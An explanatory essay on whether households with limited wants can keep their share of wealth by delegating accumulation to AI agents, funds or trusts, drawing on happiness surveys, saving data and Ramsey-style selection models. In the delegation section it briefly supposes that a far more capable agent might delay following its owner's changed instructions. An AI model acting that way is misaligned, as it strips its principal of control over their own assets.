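# Can people with limited wants keep their share of wealth by having AI agents accumulate for them?

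## People with limited wants, and agents that accumulate for them

Most people get less and less out of additional money once they reach some level of comfort. Some people, many firms and possibly some future AI systems keep accumulating anyway. If the two groups compete for long enough, wealth should shift towards the accumulators. Advanced AI could speed this up, because capital would then earn income without workers. One proposed remedy is for people with limited wants to delegate accumulation to AI agents they own or hire, or to funds and trusts they set up. These would accumulate without limit on their behalf, and people would draw on the proceeds when they need them.

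In a made-up example, a household is content with $100,000 a year and owns a $10 million fund, which an AI system manages and which earns 5% a year after inflation. The household withdraws its $100,000 each year and the system reinvests the rest. A neighbour starts with the same amount and earns the same return, but always wants more and, to make the contrast as stark as possible, spends nothing. After a hundred years the neighbour has about $1.3 billion and the household about $1.05 billion. The household's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 44.5%, and it stays at about that level afterwards. Nearly all of the loss comes early, because the fixed withdrawal becomes a smaller percentage of the fund as the fund grows.

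Now suppose the household sees no point in a growing fund. At 5%, $2 million is enough to pay out $100,000 a year forever, so it gives away the other $8 million and spends everything the rest earns. It lives exactly as before. After a century, though, it owns $2 million against the neighbour's $1.3 billion, or about 0.15% of the total. Its absolute wealth, measured by what its assets will buy, has stayed at $2 million since the gift, but its wealth share, the fraction of all wealth it owns, has fallen to almost zero.

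### What makes a want limited

A want is satiable if, beyond some level, more resources stop serving it or serve it less and less. It is insatiable if more resources always serve it, and each addition serves it about as much as the last. Bostrom illustrates the difference in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a choice between one galaxy's worth of resources for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Most people would take the single galaxy. Bostrom thinks most would also rather have a billionth of the Earth's resources than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the planet. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would value the two galaxy offers equally, because a billion galaxies can hold a billion times as many happy lives as one.

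However, two different kinds of people would turn down the billion galaxies in the lottery. The first has a bliss point, a level of consumption above which more adds no value. The second has diminishing returns, so more always adds value, but less and less. This is often written as u(x) = log x, where u(x) is the value the person gets from consuming x. Under this function, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same value, so going from $1 million to $10 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. An extra dollar at $10 million a year is worth a hundredth of what it is worth at $100,000. A person at the bliss point has no private use for another dollar, and so no private reason to check how an agent is doing with the money. A person with diminishing returns always has some reason to check, though it shrinks as their consumption grows.

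People who have a bliss point across all their wants may be rare. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on If Anyone Builds It, a site that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives oxygen as its clearest example of a satiable want. A diver whose air fails will fight to reach the surface, yet nobody hoards oxygen canisters at home. The page adds that a person with some satiable wants can still be insatiable overall. Someone who wants oxygen and also wants to make the world better will always have a use for more resources, because the second want is never satisfied. Even a single modest want can absorb endless resources if the person wants to be ever more certain that it is met, or to defend it until the end of time. A household that wants its $100,000 a year to be safe forever is in a similar position.

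This reasoning is about AI systems that people might hope to keep content, and it shows less about humans than it might seem to. It establishes that someone with one weak insatiable want would accept more if that required no sacrifice, but not that they would give up weekends to get it. Delegation matters here because a good agent would let people accumulate with almost no sacrifice, so faint wants that never affected their behaviour could start to.

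How much wealth people want also depends on what it can buy. Bostrom notes that a billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, and is left to spend the extra money on things like boats and a fifth residence. If minds could run on computers, a thousand times the money might buy a thousand times the subjective lifespan, and unlimited greed would make more sense than it does now. But Bostrom points out that a life whose later moments remember its earlier ones needs computing steps in sequence, and physics limits how many such steps extra resources can buy. Bostrom also guesses that most people would prefer a certain 2,000 more years to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble is worth 3,000 years on average.

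### Why a contented household might care about its share

One view is that a smaller share of wealth shouldn't matter to people with limited wants. The household that gave away $8 million eats the same dinners as the one that kept it, because what it can buy depends on its absolute income. Rapid growth makes this view stronger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that the world economy would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, for 5% of its output to guarantee every person alive $40,000 a year. Over the past century output per person took roughly 35 years to double, but they cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doublings could come every year or even every month once machines match human minds. In a world that rich, they argue, it might not matter much whether the wealthy give away 0.1% or 10%,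 as long as they give something. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes an even more lopsided case, in which a speculative bargain between superintelligent machines leaves humans with a thousand galaxies out of a hundred billion. That share is one part in a hundred million, but it would be far more than enough to satisfy most human wants.

For a large class of wants this view is right. It gets into difficulty with goods that nobody can make more of.

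Land is the standard example. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers an economy in which AI can do all the work that people do, and writes its output as

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital such as factories, and W is land, whose quantity is fixed. Barnett uses this to argue that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, but the same formula has a consequence for people who live on property. In a competitive market the rent on a unit of land equals what one more unit would add to output, which works out as cY/W. Since W cannot grow, rent rises in step with total output. A household that spends a fixed sum m on land therefore gets m · W/(cY) of it. If output grows fiftyfold, the household's plot shrinks to a fiftieth of its old size. If the household's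 spending stays a constant share of output, the plot stays as it was. For anything in fixed supply, then, a buyer's share of total spending decides how much that buyer gets.

Barnett expects technical progress to delay this squeeze, possibly for many years, until innovation reaches physical limits and land and energy become the main constraints. AI systems could then bid up the price of land, since the same land can grow food or hold computers, and food would become expensive. Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. That is true, but if land rents rise, a fixed dividend gives less protection than one that grows with the economy. A household that mainly wants films and medicine would hardly notice the higher rents, but one that wants a particular bay to itself would.

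All of this assumes that courts enforce titles and that nobody takes the bay by force. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that chimpanzees are endangered even though their wants are modest and plenty of humans wish them well, because humans also want land and timber. Unlike the chimpanzees, the household has a deed to its home, but the deed protects it only as far as the state will enforce it. States have so far had strong reasons to keep their people productive and reasonably content. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an online essay, argues that AI which replaces labour weakens those reasons while making existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) finds that labour's share of income tends to zero in a model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. If so, a threat to stop working would have little effect.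 Bostrom and colleagues add that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support and keep more of the national output for itself.

Wealth is one of the few things that might replace labour as a source of protection. It pays for lawyers, lobbyists and guards, and the outcome of a lawsuit or an arms race depends a good deal on how much each side spends relative to the other, so here too the share of wealth matters more than the amount. The claim that wealth would protect people is plausible but untested. None of these works measures how much safety a given share would buy, and a large fortune with an inattentive owner might attract confiscation instead.

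Some wants reach beyond the household's own life, and some of these cost little to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about farm animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor, but even this slight concern is enough for a ban once the country is rich enough. They limit this kind of optimism to wants that meet no direct opposition and compete with other wants only for resources. Many wants fail that condition. If one household wants a valley left wild and another wants it built over, growth does not give both of them what they want, and their relative wealth may well decide which one gets its way. The want for rank fails the condition by definition, since no amount of wealth can put everybody at the top of the [Forbes rich list](about:blank).

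A household can be satisfied with what it consumes and still always want more to give away. For example, a utilitarian who wants to fill a billion galaxies with happy lives may be content with a small flat.

### Handing the work to an agent

Suppose the household does want to keep its share. It cannot do so by working harder if machines do all work better and more cheaply. Delegation is conceivable because the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued can be separated, although they usually come together in one person. A farmer who feeds a family does the work, decides what it is for, and eats with the people it is for. When someone pays a gardener to tend a mother's grave, the gardener supplies the labour, the payer's attachment directs it, and the grave is the thing valued.

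The household wants a house, some schooling and a quiet life, and its AI system does the work of providing them. The system can work hard even though these wants are modest. It can run the household's fund just as the neighbour's system runs the neighbour's, and the difference in taste shows up only when somebody spends the money. The general form of this idea is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that humans can match any way of gaining influence open to an unaligned AI of similar size.

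The household can set up such an arrangement in several ways. If it owns the agent, it keeps everything the agent earns and is responsible for keeping the agent secure and under instruction. If it hires one, the household keeps its assets, but a firm owns the system, charges for it, and probably serves the neighbour as well. If it endows a trust, it gives up legal title, and trustees, human or automated, manage the wealth for named beneficiaries under a deed. A trust can outlive its founder and protect the wealth from a spendthrift heir, but it also makes it harder for anyone to change the arrangement later.

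Whichever form the household chooses, delegation preserves its position only under three conditions.

The agent has to grow the wealth as fast as rivals grow theirs. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, from Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument that this would happen almost automatically, because everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed while the total soared. But small gaps in returns matter a great deal. If the household's fund earns 4% while the neighbour's earns 5%, the household ends the century with about $380 million and 22% of the combined wealth instead of 44.5%, and its share keeps falling. Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to expect gaps even for careful investors. Stakes in private companies and secretive start-ups are often not for sale, a new kind of asset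 may have made most of its gains before a fund can buy in, and some rivals will bet everything on one technology, so a lucky one will overtake every diversified owner.

The gains also have to reach the principal, the person or group the agent acts for. If a manager matches the neighbour's 5% return but keeps one percentage point of it each year, the household ends up with the same $380 million.

Finally, the principal has to be able to direct how the gains are used. After decades of drawing $100,000 a year, the household may need its agent to stop reinvesting and buy land, pay for its defence or back a cause, and the agent has to comply. A trust deed might forbid the change. A far more capable agent might have its own reasons to delay, and heirs who have never given it an order might not know how to insist. Landed aristocracies, which lived on rents while stewards ran their estates, are one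 precedent for this arrangement. A household with limited wants is especially vulnerable to losing control because, as long as the $100,000 arrives each year, it has no everyday reason to check whether the agent would still follow its instructions.

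## Surveys and saving data on whether wants are limited

Delegating accumulation is only worth discussing if many people have limited wants. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno tested this by asking about 8,000 people in 33 countries how much money they would like to have. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes the method. Respondents imagined their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and then picked one of several hypothetical lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain and Bongiorno used lotteries because the thought of long hours, risky investments or crime might otherwise have put people off choosing large sums.

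In every country only a minority chose the $100 billion, from 8% to 39%. According to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, most people in 86% of the countries thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, very few people chose $1 billion, and a second cluster chose $100 billion, including 32% of Americans in the first of the two samples. The respondents seem more like two groups, or people reading the question in two ways, than one group whose wants vary by degree.

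Diminishing returns or a bliss point alone can't explain the modest choices, because the larger prizes cost nothing extra. Anyone with diminishing returns should still have taken the $100 billion, and anyone with a bliss point could have taken it and given the surplus away. People who turned it down either saw a drawback in being that rich, such as the bother or the indecency of it, or treated the question as a request to price their ideal life. Their choice of prize doesn't show which explanation applies, but the difference matters for delegation. Someone who was pricing a house and a quiet life might welcome an agent that accumulates wealth in the background, while someone who thinks nobody should own $100 billion won't want an agent to hold it for them.

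Bain and Bongiorno also asked what people would do with the money. Those who chose the top prize were more likely than others to mention social problems, although Reynolds notes that most of them would have spent it on themselves. They ranked other people's welfare no higher than others did, and ranked success and power higher. A few may be content with a small flat and want endless money to give away, but that probably doesn't describe most of them.

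Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life?* reports a sample of about 220 people per country, so chance could move the higher national figures by six percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that almost none of the respondents can have owned $10 million, so they were guessing where they would stop. The economist Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, cites a historian's account of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. Psychologists call the general tendency hedonic adaptation. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* describes how people get used to higher incomes and come to expect and want more. Someone who names $10 million as a limit may therefore raise it after reaching $8 million.

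### Does well-being level off?

Research on happiness avoids some of this guesswork because it compares how people at different incomes feel. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to an American survey to conclude that happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year, which was for years the best-known answer. Matthew Killingsworth later asked 33,391 employed American adults to rate how they felt at that moment, prompting them on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks. He found no income at which happiness stopped rising.

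The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They report that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. In the middle of the distribution it kept rising with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They attribute the old plateau to the earlier survey's yes-or-no questions. Most people with decent incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could detect misery but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

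If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, each extra dollar adds less, but there is no bliss point beyond which more money stops helping. The gains are small, with median happiness differing by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That is roughly four doublings of income, so each doubling adds a little over a point. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a headache had more than three times the effect of a fourfold difference in income. Someone with preferences like these could reasonably choose not to pursue more money, but might still be glad to have an agent do it.

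Two critiques from 2024 cast doubt on the exception for unhappy people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that their method let happiness jump at the threshold. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve, and any flattening began only after $200,000, where there are few data. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the least happy 15% of people on $50,000 and the least happy 15% on $200,000 are different people. A raise might lift somebody out of the unhappy group. So nobody has yet identified a group for whom money stops helping. But Rohrer and Wenz's point about causes also applies to the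 rise in happiness with income, since happier people may earn more.

Ordinary surveys include too few very rich people to be much use for studying them. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, note that in several large surveys only a few per cent of respondents, or fewer, had incomes above $120,000 or $150,000. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, therefore compared 33,269 Americans with 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, low earners averaged just above 4, people on $100,000 about 4.6, and the wealthy between 5.5 and 6 (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024). This gap is much bigger than the gap in momentary happiness.

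However, the wealthy groups came from separate studies, and nobody asked them how they felt from moment to moment. The difference between life satisfaction and daily mood may matter, because *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American and German data that found no link between income and daily happiness. The case for a plateau in life satisfaction is weak, but whether daily mood plateaus depends on which data are used.

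### What people do with a surplus

Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do, though one might expect them to save little if most people want only so much. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, followed American households through the 1980s and measured saving as the growth in each household's wealth, including gains on assets it already held. The median household in the bottom fifth by income saved 1% of its income. The figure was 24% in the top fifth, 37% in the top 5%, and 51% in the top 1%, though the last figure rests on roughly a hundred households. People also tend to save the extra income from an unusually good year, so Dynan and colleagues repeated the test using signs of long-run income, such as the value of a household's cars. Richer households still saved a larger share, but the figure for the top 1% fell to 36%.

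Saez and Zucman (2015), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, cover a much longer period and also find that wealthier families save a larger share of their income. The bottom 90% of families by wealth save about 3% of their income, the next 9% about 15%, and the top 1% between 20% and 25%.

These figures don't measure how much people want. A household that needs $100,000 a year and receives $1 million will save 90% of its income because it can't think of anything else to buy. Low saving at the bottom doesn't show contentment either. From 1998 to 2008, the bottom 90% of American families spent more than they earned, mostly by taking on mortgage debt. People with limited wants therefore lose their share of wealth mainly when they respond to having enough by working less, giving money away or choosing safe investments with low returns.

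How people use the surplus in old age is more revealing. People who save for their own later spending should eventually run their wealth down or buy annuities, which pay an income for life. Carroll finds that the average American household over 65 had about 55% of its wealth in annuity-like form, counting Social Security and the home, but the richest 1% had only 10%, and their wealth did not noticeably fall after 65. Patience doesn't explain why they held so much, because even simulated savers who valued the distant future as highly as the present accumulated far less than the real top 1%.

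The desire to leave money to heirs doesn't seem to explain why the rich keep saving either. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save. Essentially none of the wealthy elderly without children reported spending more than their income, though they are a small group.

Carroll's alternative is that people value wealth itself, or something that comes with owning it. In the simplest version a person divides lifetime resources w between consumption c and wealth left over, w − c, so as to maximise

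−1/c + log(w − c + 1).

In this model, where c is consumption and w is total resources, the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1/c², which falls quickly, and the value of an extra unit of wealth is 1/(w − c + 1), which falls slowly. Someone with resources of 1 spends everything, someone with 5 spends 2 and keeps 60%, and someone with 109 spends 10 and keeps 91%. The share kept approaches 100% as resources grow. A person can therefore be nearly satiated in consumption and still save at an ever higher rate. This requires only a "modest amount of greed", provided the greed fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending. H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, said that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was, and he called money a way of keeping score.

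Dynan and colleagues put more weight on bequests and on fear of large medical bills and lost income. This explanation is plausible for a household with $2 million, but less so for Bill Gates, who Carroll estimates would have had to spend over $10 million a day on goods and services just to stop getting richer. Still, Carroll's evidence for a love of wealth consists largely of remarks by and about very rich people, and Carroll acknowledges the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that one can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour.

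The equation also doesn't separate greed from a wish for status or power, pride in doing a job well, or plans for a foundation, because all of these motives lead to the same saving. Someone who wants power or a foundation could happily leave the accumulating to an AI agent, but someone who enjoys accumulating would be handing over the part they like.

### Wanting more than other people have

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) divided needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought that growth could satisfy these within a century, after which people would turn their energies to other things. Satisfying relative needs "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes allowed that these needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of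 living.

Even limited wants can make people compete for wealth if those wants depend on what others have. In a town of 100 households, average wealth is total wealth divided by 100, so a household that wants twice the average wants 2% of the town's wealth. That want is limited, but the amount of money needed to meet it grows as fast as the town's total wealth. If all 100 households want twice the average, their wants add up to 200% of the town's wealth, so they can't all succeed, however good their AI agents are. They could all have the average at once, but a household that wants only that still needs its wealth to grow as fast as everyone else's.

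Some evidence suggests that people's needs do divide in this way. In Chinese data, *Income and Well-Being* finds that people with higher incomes were happier and had fewer negative emotions. People in richer counties also had fewer negative emotions, but they weren't happier. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that money relieves hunger and cold whatever the neighbours earn, while happiness depends more on comparison.

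Keynes also expected a 15-hour working week, but most people work longer than that. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. People may be working long hours because they still need the money, rather than out of rivalry.

Keynes predicted that even in an age of plenty many people would "blindly pursue wealth", and that others would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. He may be right that the applause will stop, but the people who pursue wealth could still end up owning nearly everything. Suppose that out of 100 people, 80 stop accumulating at $10 million and 20 never stop, a split within the range of the answers in Bain and Bongiorno's survey. While everyone has less than $10 million, the two groups may behave the same way. If growth then raises average wealth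 to $100 million, the 80 own $800 million out of $10 billion, or 8%, and the other 20 own 92%.

Saez and Zucman estimate that the top 1% held 42% of American wealth in 2012. They attribute the rise in concentration since the 1970s mainly to soaring top incomes, along with the fall in middle-class saving. Bain found that unlimited wants were about as common at every socioeconomic level. Today's concentration is therefore poor evidence that people with unlimited wants have already gained share at the expense of people with limited wants. Most people have never been rich enough for a $10 million limit to matter, and it would begin to matter only if AI made them rich enough to reach it.

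## Models of which savers end up owning the wealth

Economists have studied for almost a century what happens when different kinds of savers share one economy for a very long time. A saver's share of the wealth might shrink because of limited wants, impatience or wrong beliefs about investments, and the models measure all three effects on the same scale.

### Patient and impatient families

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) mostly asks how much a nation should save, but on the last two pages he imagines families that live forever and differ only in their discount rates. A discount rate measures how much less someone values a benefit for each year it is delayed, so a low rate means patience. Each family needs some minimum income to stay alive and can reach bliss, the most satisfaction it is capable of, on some larger but finite income.

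If investments return more than a family's discount rate, the family saves and keeps raising its consumption until it reaches bliss. If they return less, the family spends its capital and then borrows until it is down to bare subsistence. Ramsey concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Everyone in Ramsey's model has limited wants, yet the thrifty still do well and save a large share of their income at first. In one illustration, a family needs £5,000 a year to satisfy its wants fully. Ramsey calculated that if its income is £500 and it cares about the future as much as the present, it should save about £300. Several thrifty families can also coexist, because each stops accumulating once it has enough.

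Adding one insatiable family changes this. Suppose the return has settled at 4%, and a family joins with a discount rate of 2% and no bliss point. It keeps accumulating while the return is above 2%. More capital lowers the return in this economy, so the return falls towards 2%. A family with a discount rate of 3%, which had just enough capital for bliss at the old return, then gets only about half the income it needs. Because the return is below its discount rate, it runs its capital down instead of rebuilding it. A family with a discount rate of 1% would save to make up the shortfall. So satiable families can keep enough capital for bliss alongside an insatiable one only if they are more patient.

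Much later work starts from a version that the economist Robert Becker published in 1980, which has no bliss point and no borrowing. *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen, 2012) explains that a household in this model keeps its wealth constant only if the return equals its discount rate. All households earn the same return, so those with different discount rates can't all keep their wealth constant. In the long run, the return matches the lowest discount rate in the population, and everyone less patient spends what they own until nothing is left.

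In *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013), Mitra and Sorger proved that the most patient household in an economy of this kind always ends up owning all the capital, wherever the economy starts. This happens after some finite time, so the household doesn't just get closer and closer to owning everything. According to Hayashi (2020), the households' earnings and starting capital don't affect the outcome. But Ramsey thought an economy might need centuries to settle.

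The households without capital still earn wages, but that protects them only as long as somebody needs their labour.

Later economists found quite a few exceptions. In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an economy in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital, though they found a condition on technology that rules this out. Suen lists several more exceptions, including a progressive tax and savers who know they are large enough to influence the return.

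Newcomers can also affect who ends up owning the wealth. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth and nobody providing for them. Depending on the details, either the most patient still own everything or some less patient people own capital too. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy moves the economy from the first outcome to the second.

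The exception that best matches the psychology of rich people is a taste for wealth itself, which Carroll used to explain why they keep saving. Suen adds this taste to Becker's model and finds that impatient households then keep some wealth even when the return is below their discount rate, because they like owning it. When Suen also adds differences in education, the model reproduces American wealth and income inequality fairly well. Tsukahara, in *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, finds that the *least* patient household could end up with all the capital if households value wealth and capital isn't very productive. I don't expect that case to occur, but it shows that the most patient households end up with all the capital only under particular assumptions about what else people want.

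### Why growth makes limited wants expensive

How quickly people lose interest in extra consumption has a large effect on who ends up with the capital in an economy that keeps growing, but no effect in Becker's economy, which eventually stops growing.

Economists measure this loss of interest by curvature, c. If someone consumes x, an extra dollar is worth x^(−c) to them. With a curvature of 1, the logarithmic case, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With a curvature of 3, doubling consumption cuts it to an eighth. The total value of consumption then approaches a ceiling without reaching it, so high curvature is a mild form of satiability.

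A short argument links curvature to saving. Call the yearly return r and the discount rate d. Someone who puts off spending a dollar for a year has 1 + r dollars to spend then. If they have planned well, they can't gain by moving a dollar in either direction, so the value they place on an extra dollar must fall by r − d a year. That is one of Ramsey's equations. If their consumption grows at rate g, then x^(−c) falls at rate c · g. Setting the two equal gives

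g = (r − d)/c.

For someone who lives entirely on investments with a steady return, wealth grows at this rate too.

Suppose two people each start with 100, earn 10% a year and have a discount rate of 1%. The first has a curvature of 1, so their wealth grows at 9% a year and they spend 1% of it annually. The second has a curvature of 3, so their wealth grows at only 3% and they spend 7%. After 50 years of continuous compounding, the first has about 9,000 and the second about 450, so an even split has become roughly 95 to 5. They are equally patient and equally good at investing, but the second spends more now because they expect to be much richer later, when an extra dollar will mean little to them.

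An impatient person with a curvature of 1 and a discount rate of 7% would also grow at 3%, so the two would look the same from the outside. But the discount rate has to be exactly 7%, or one of them gradually falls behind. In the general case covered by *On the Impatience Foundations of Long-run Heterogeneity*, two different consumers with fixed discount rates can grow at the same rate only under an "implausible knife-edge condition" on their preferences and the technology.

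### Adding mistakes about investments

People also lose wealth by investing on wrong beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey models of market selection, in which wealth shifts over time towards those whose saving and investing make it grow fastest. In their main example, traders bet with each other every period on which of two things will happen. The market price of each bet is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Traders with more accurate beliefs gain wealth over time, and so gain influence over the price.

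The cost of a wrong belief works out as

e = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the true probability and q is what the trader believes. If a coin is fair and a trader thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, e is about 0.02. The trader's wealth then shrinks by about 2% per bet on average, relative to someone with the right belief. After 100 bets, a trader who began with half the wealth would typically have about 11.5% of it. With one bet a year, the mistake costs as much as a discount rate two percentage points higher.

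If the economy can't grow beyond some size and people can trade claims on every possible event, only traders with the lowest d + e survive, meaning that their consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. Curvature doesn't affect who survives, because total consumption has a ceiling. Nobody can get richer without limit, so the falling value of extra consumption can't hold back anyone's saving forever.

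If the economy grows at a steady rate G, Blume and Easley's formula amounts to giving the long-run advantage to whoever has the lowest

d + e + c · G.

A patient person with limited wants might have a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 3, while a less patient person has a discount rate of 4% and a curvature of 1. Neither makes mistakes. Each person's score is their discount rate plus their curvature times the growth rate, and the person with the lower score ends up owning the wealth. In an economy that doesn't grow, the scores are 1% and 4%, so the wealth goes to the patient person. Above 1.5% growth, it goes to the less patient one; at 3%, for example, the scores are 10% and 7%. If AI speeds up growth, patience will do less to make up for limited wants.

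Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, calls a score of this kind a survival index and shows that an investor survives only if theirs is the lowest. Small differences in preferences are enough to let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market. When everyone has the same preferences, investors with wrong beliefs lose out, but extremely slowly in Yan's calibrations. This slowness should temper the whole argument. If two equal fortunes grow at rates half a percentage point apart, the slower one takes about 139 years to fall to half the size of the faster one. The gap in the 95-to-5 example is much larger, at six percentage points, and it depends on a 10% return lasting 50 years.

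A person who wants only to keep up with the neighbours may save more, and keep more of the world's wealth, than someone who is content whatever the neighbours have. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) studies people whose sense of a normal standard of living rises with the economy. Among otherwise identical people with a curvature above 1, the one whose standard rises most with the economy survives, because rising standards keep extra consumption valuable. If someone's standard rises half as fast as the economy, a curvature of 3 affects their saving as though it were 2.

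All of these formulas assume that curvature stays the same as people get richer, but it might keep rising, as it would for someone who gets ever closer to having enough. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds that selection against bad forecasters works if either the size of the economy or curvature has an upper limit. If both can rise without limit, people with worse forecasts can keep a share of consumption permanently, because when curvature is very high, even a large disagreement about the value of an extra dollar makes only a small difference to consumption. This is somewhat reassuring for people who are nearly satisfied and bad at forecasting. But both traders in the model have the same wants, so the result shows little about how such people would fare against insatiable rivals.

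### What a fixed income costs

A household with a bliss point doesn't fit the growth formula, because its spending stops rising altogether. Suppose it starts with 100, earns 10% a year, and spends 2 a year for ever. If it reinvests the rest, its wealth after t years is

20 + 80 · e^(0.1t).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and 20 is the amount of capital that yields 2 a year at 10%. In effect, the household sets aside 20 to live on and lets the other 80 grow untouched. A full saver, who spends nothing, would have 100 · e^(0.1t). As with the $10 million fund in the opening example, the household's limited spending causes a one-time loss, which leaves it with 80% of the full saver's wealth.

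A household that instead spends 2% of its wealth every year also begins by spending 2, but its wealth grows at 8% rather than 10%. It has 37% of the full saver's wealth after 50 years and 14% after 100, and that percentage keeps falling.

Everyone spends something, but some people could come close to being full savers. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (Ma and Toda, 2025) analyses savers who value both consumption and wealth. If the value of extra wealth fades more slowly than the value of extra consumption, the share of wealth they spend each year shrinks towards zero as they get richer. As wealth grows, consumption becomes proportional to wealth raised to a power, which is the curvature for wealth divided by the curvature for consumption. In Carroll's equation these are 1 and 2, so the power is one half, and someone who becomes a hundred times richer spends only about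 ten times as much. In a calibrated version of Ma and Toda's model, this pattern already holds closely for the richest 1%, and rich households save at high rates, as they do in the data. Without the taste for wealth, rich households in the model run their wealth down.

Suppose such a wealth lover follows the square-root pattern exactly and also starts with 100 and spends 2 in the first year. Their wealth after t years is (2 + 8 · e^(0.05t))², which ends up at 64% of the full saver's. So the household that wants 2 a year and reinvests the rest ends up with more than the wealth lover.

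| Saver | Wealth after 50 years | Spending in year 50 | Eventual share of a full saver's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing | 14,841 | 0 | 100% |
| Spends 2 a year | 11,893 | 2 | 80% |
| Spends in proportion to the square root of wealth | 9,892 | 20 | 64% |
| Spends 2% of wealth | 5,460 | 109 | 0% |

The 80% depends on the rate of return and on how fast the household's spending grows. At a 5% return, the household would need 40 to fund its spending of 2 a year, and it would end up at 60%. At 2%, its spending would use up the whole return, and the fund would never grow. If spending grows by 5% a year, perhaps because land gets more expensive, the household would need 2/(0.10 − 0.05), or 40, at a 10% return. If spending grows by 8% a year, it would need 100, which is everything it has.

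The household also has to start out rich. At a 10% return, a household that starts with 20 can spend 2 a year forever, but it has no surplus to grow. Someone who wants to spend $100,000 a year would need more than $1 million for the strategy to work.

Another problem is that a bliss-point household has no reason of its own to follow this strategy. Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving when they reach bliss. A household that did the same here would keep only 20 and end up like the one that gave away $8 million.

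### Following a rule instead of one's wants

Markets move wealth according to what people do with their money, whatever their reasons. Blume and Easley compare this to biology, where selection acts directly on an organism's traits and only indirectly on its genes. In a market, the traits are a saving rule, which sets how much of one's wealth to invest, and a portfolio rule, which divides the investment between assets. A household that wants only 2 a year can therefore have an agent save and invest as an insatiable person would.

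Blume and Easley report their 1992 result that a trader eventually owns everything if their rule for saving and betting gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's. Saving as much as any rival and dividing the money between bets according to their true probabilities gives the highest possible rate. A trader with a curvature of 1, correct beliefs and enough patience would choose this rule anyway, while anyone else would have to commit to it.

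The fixed-draw household comes close to the winning saving rule without giving anything up, and its saving rate gets closer to a full saver's over time. In the first year it spends 2 out of an income of 10, saving 80%. In year 50 it spends 2 out of about 1,189, saving 99.8%.

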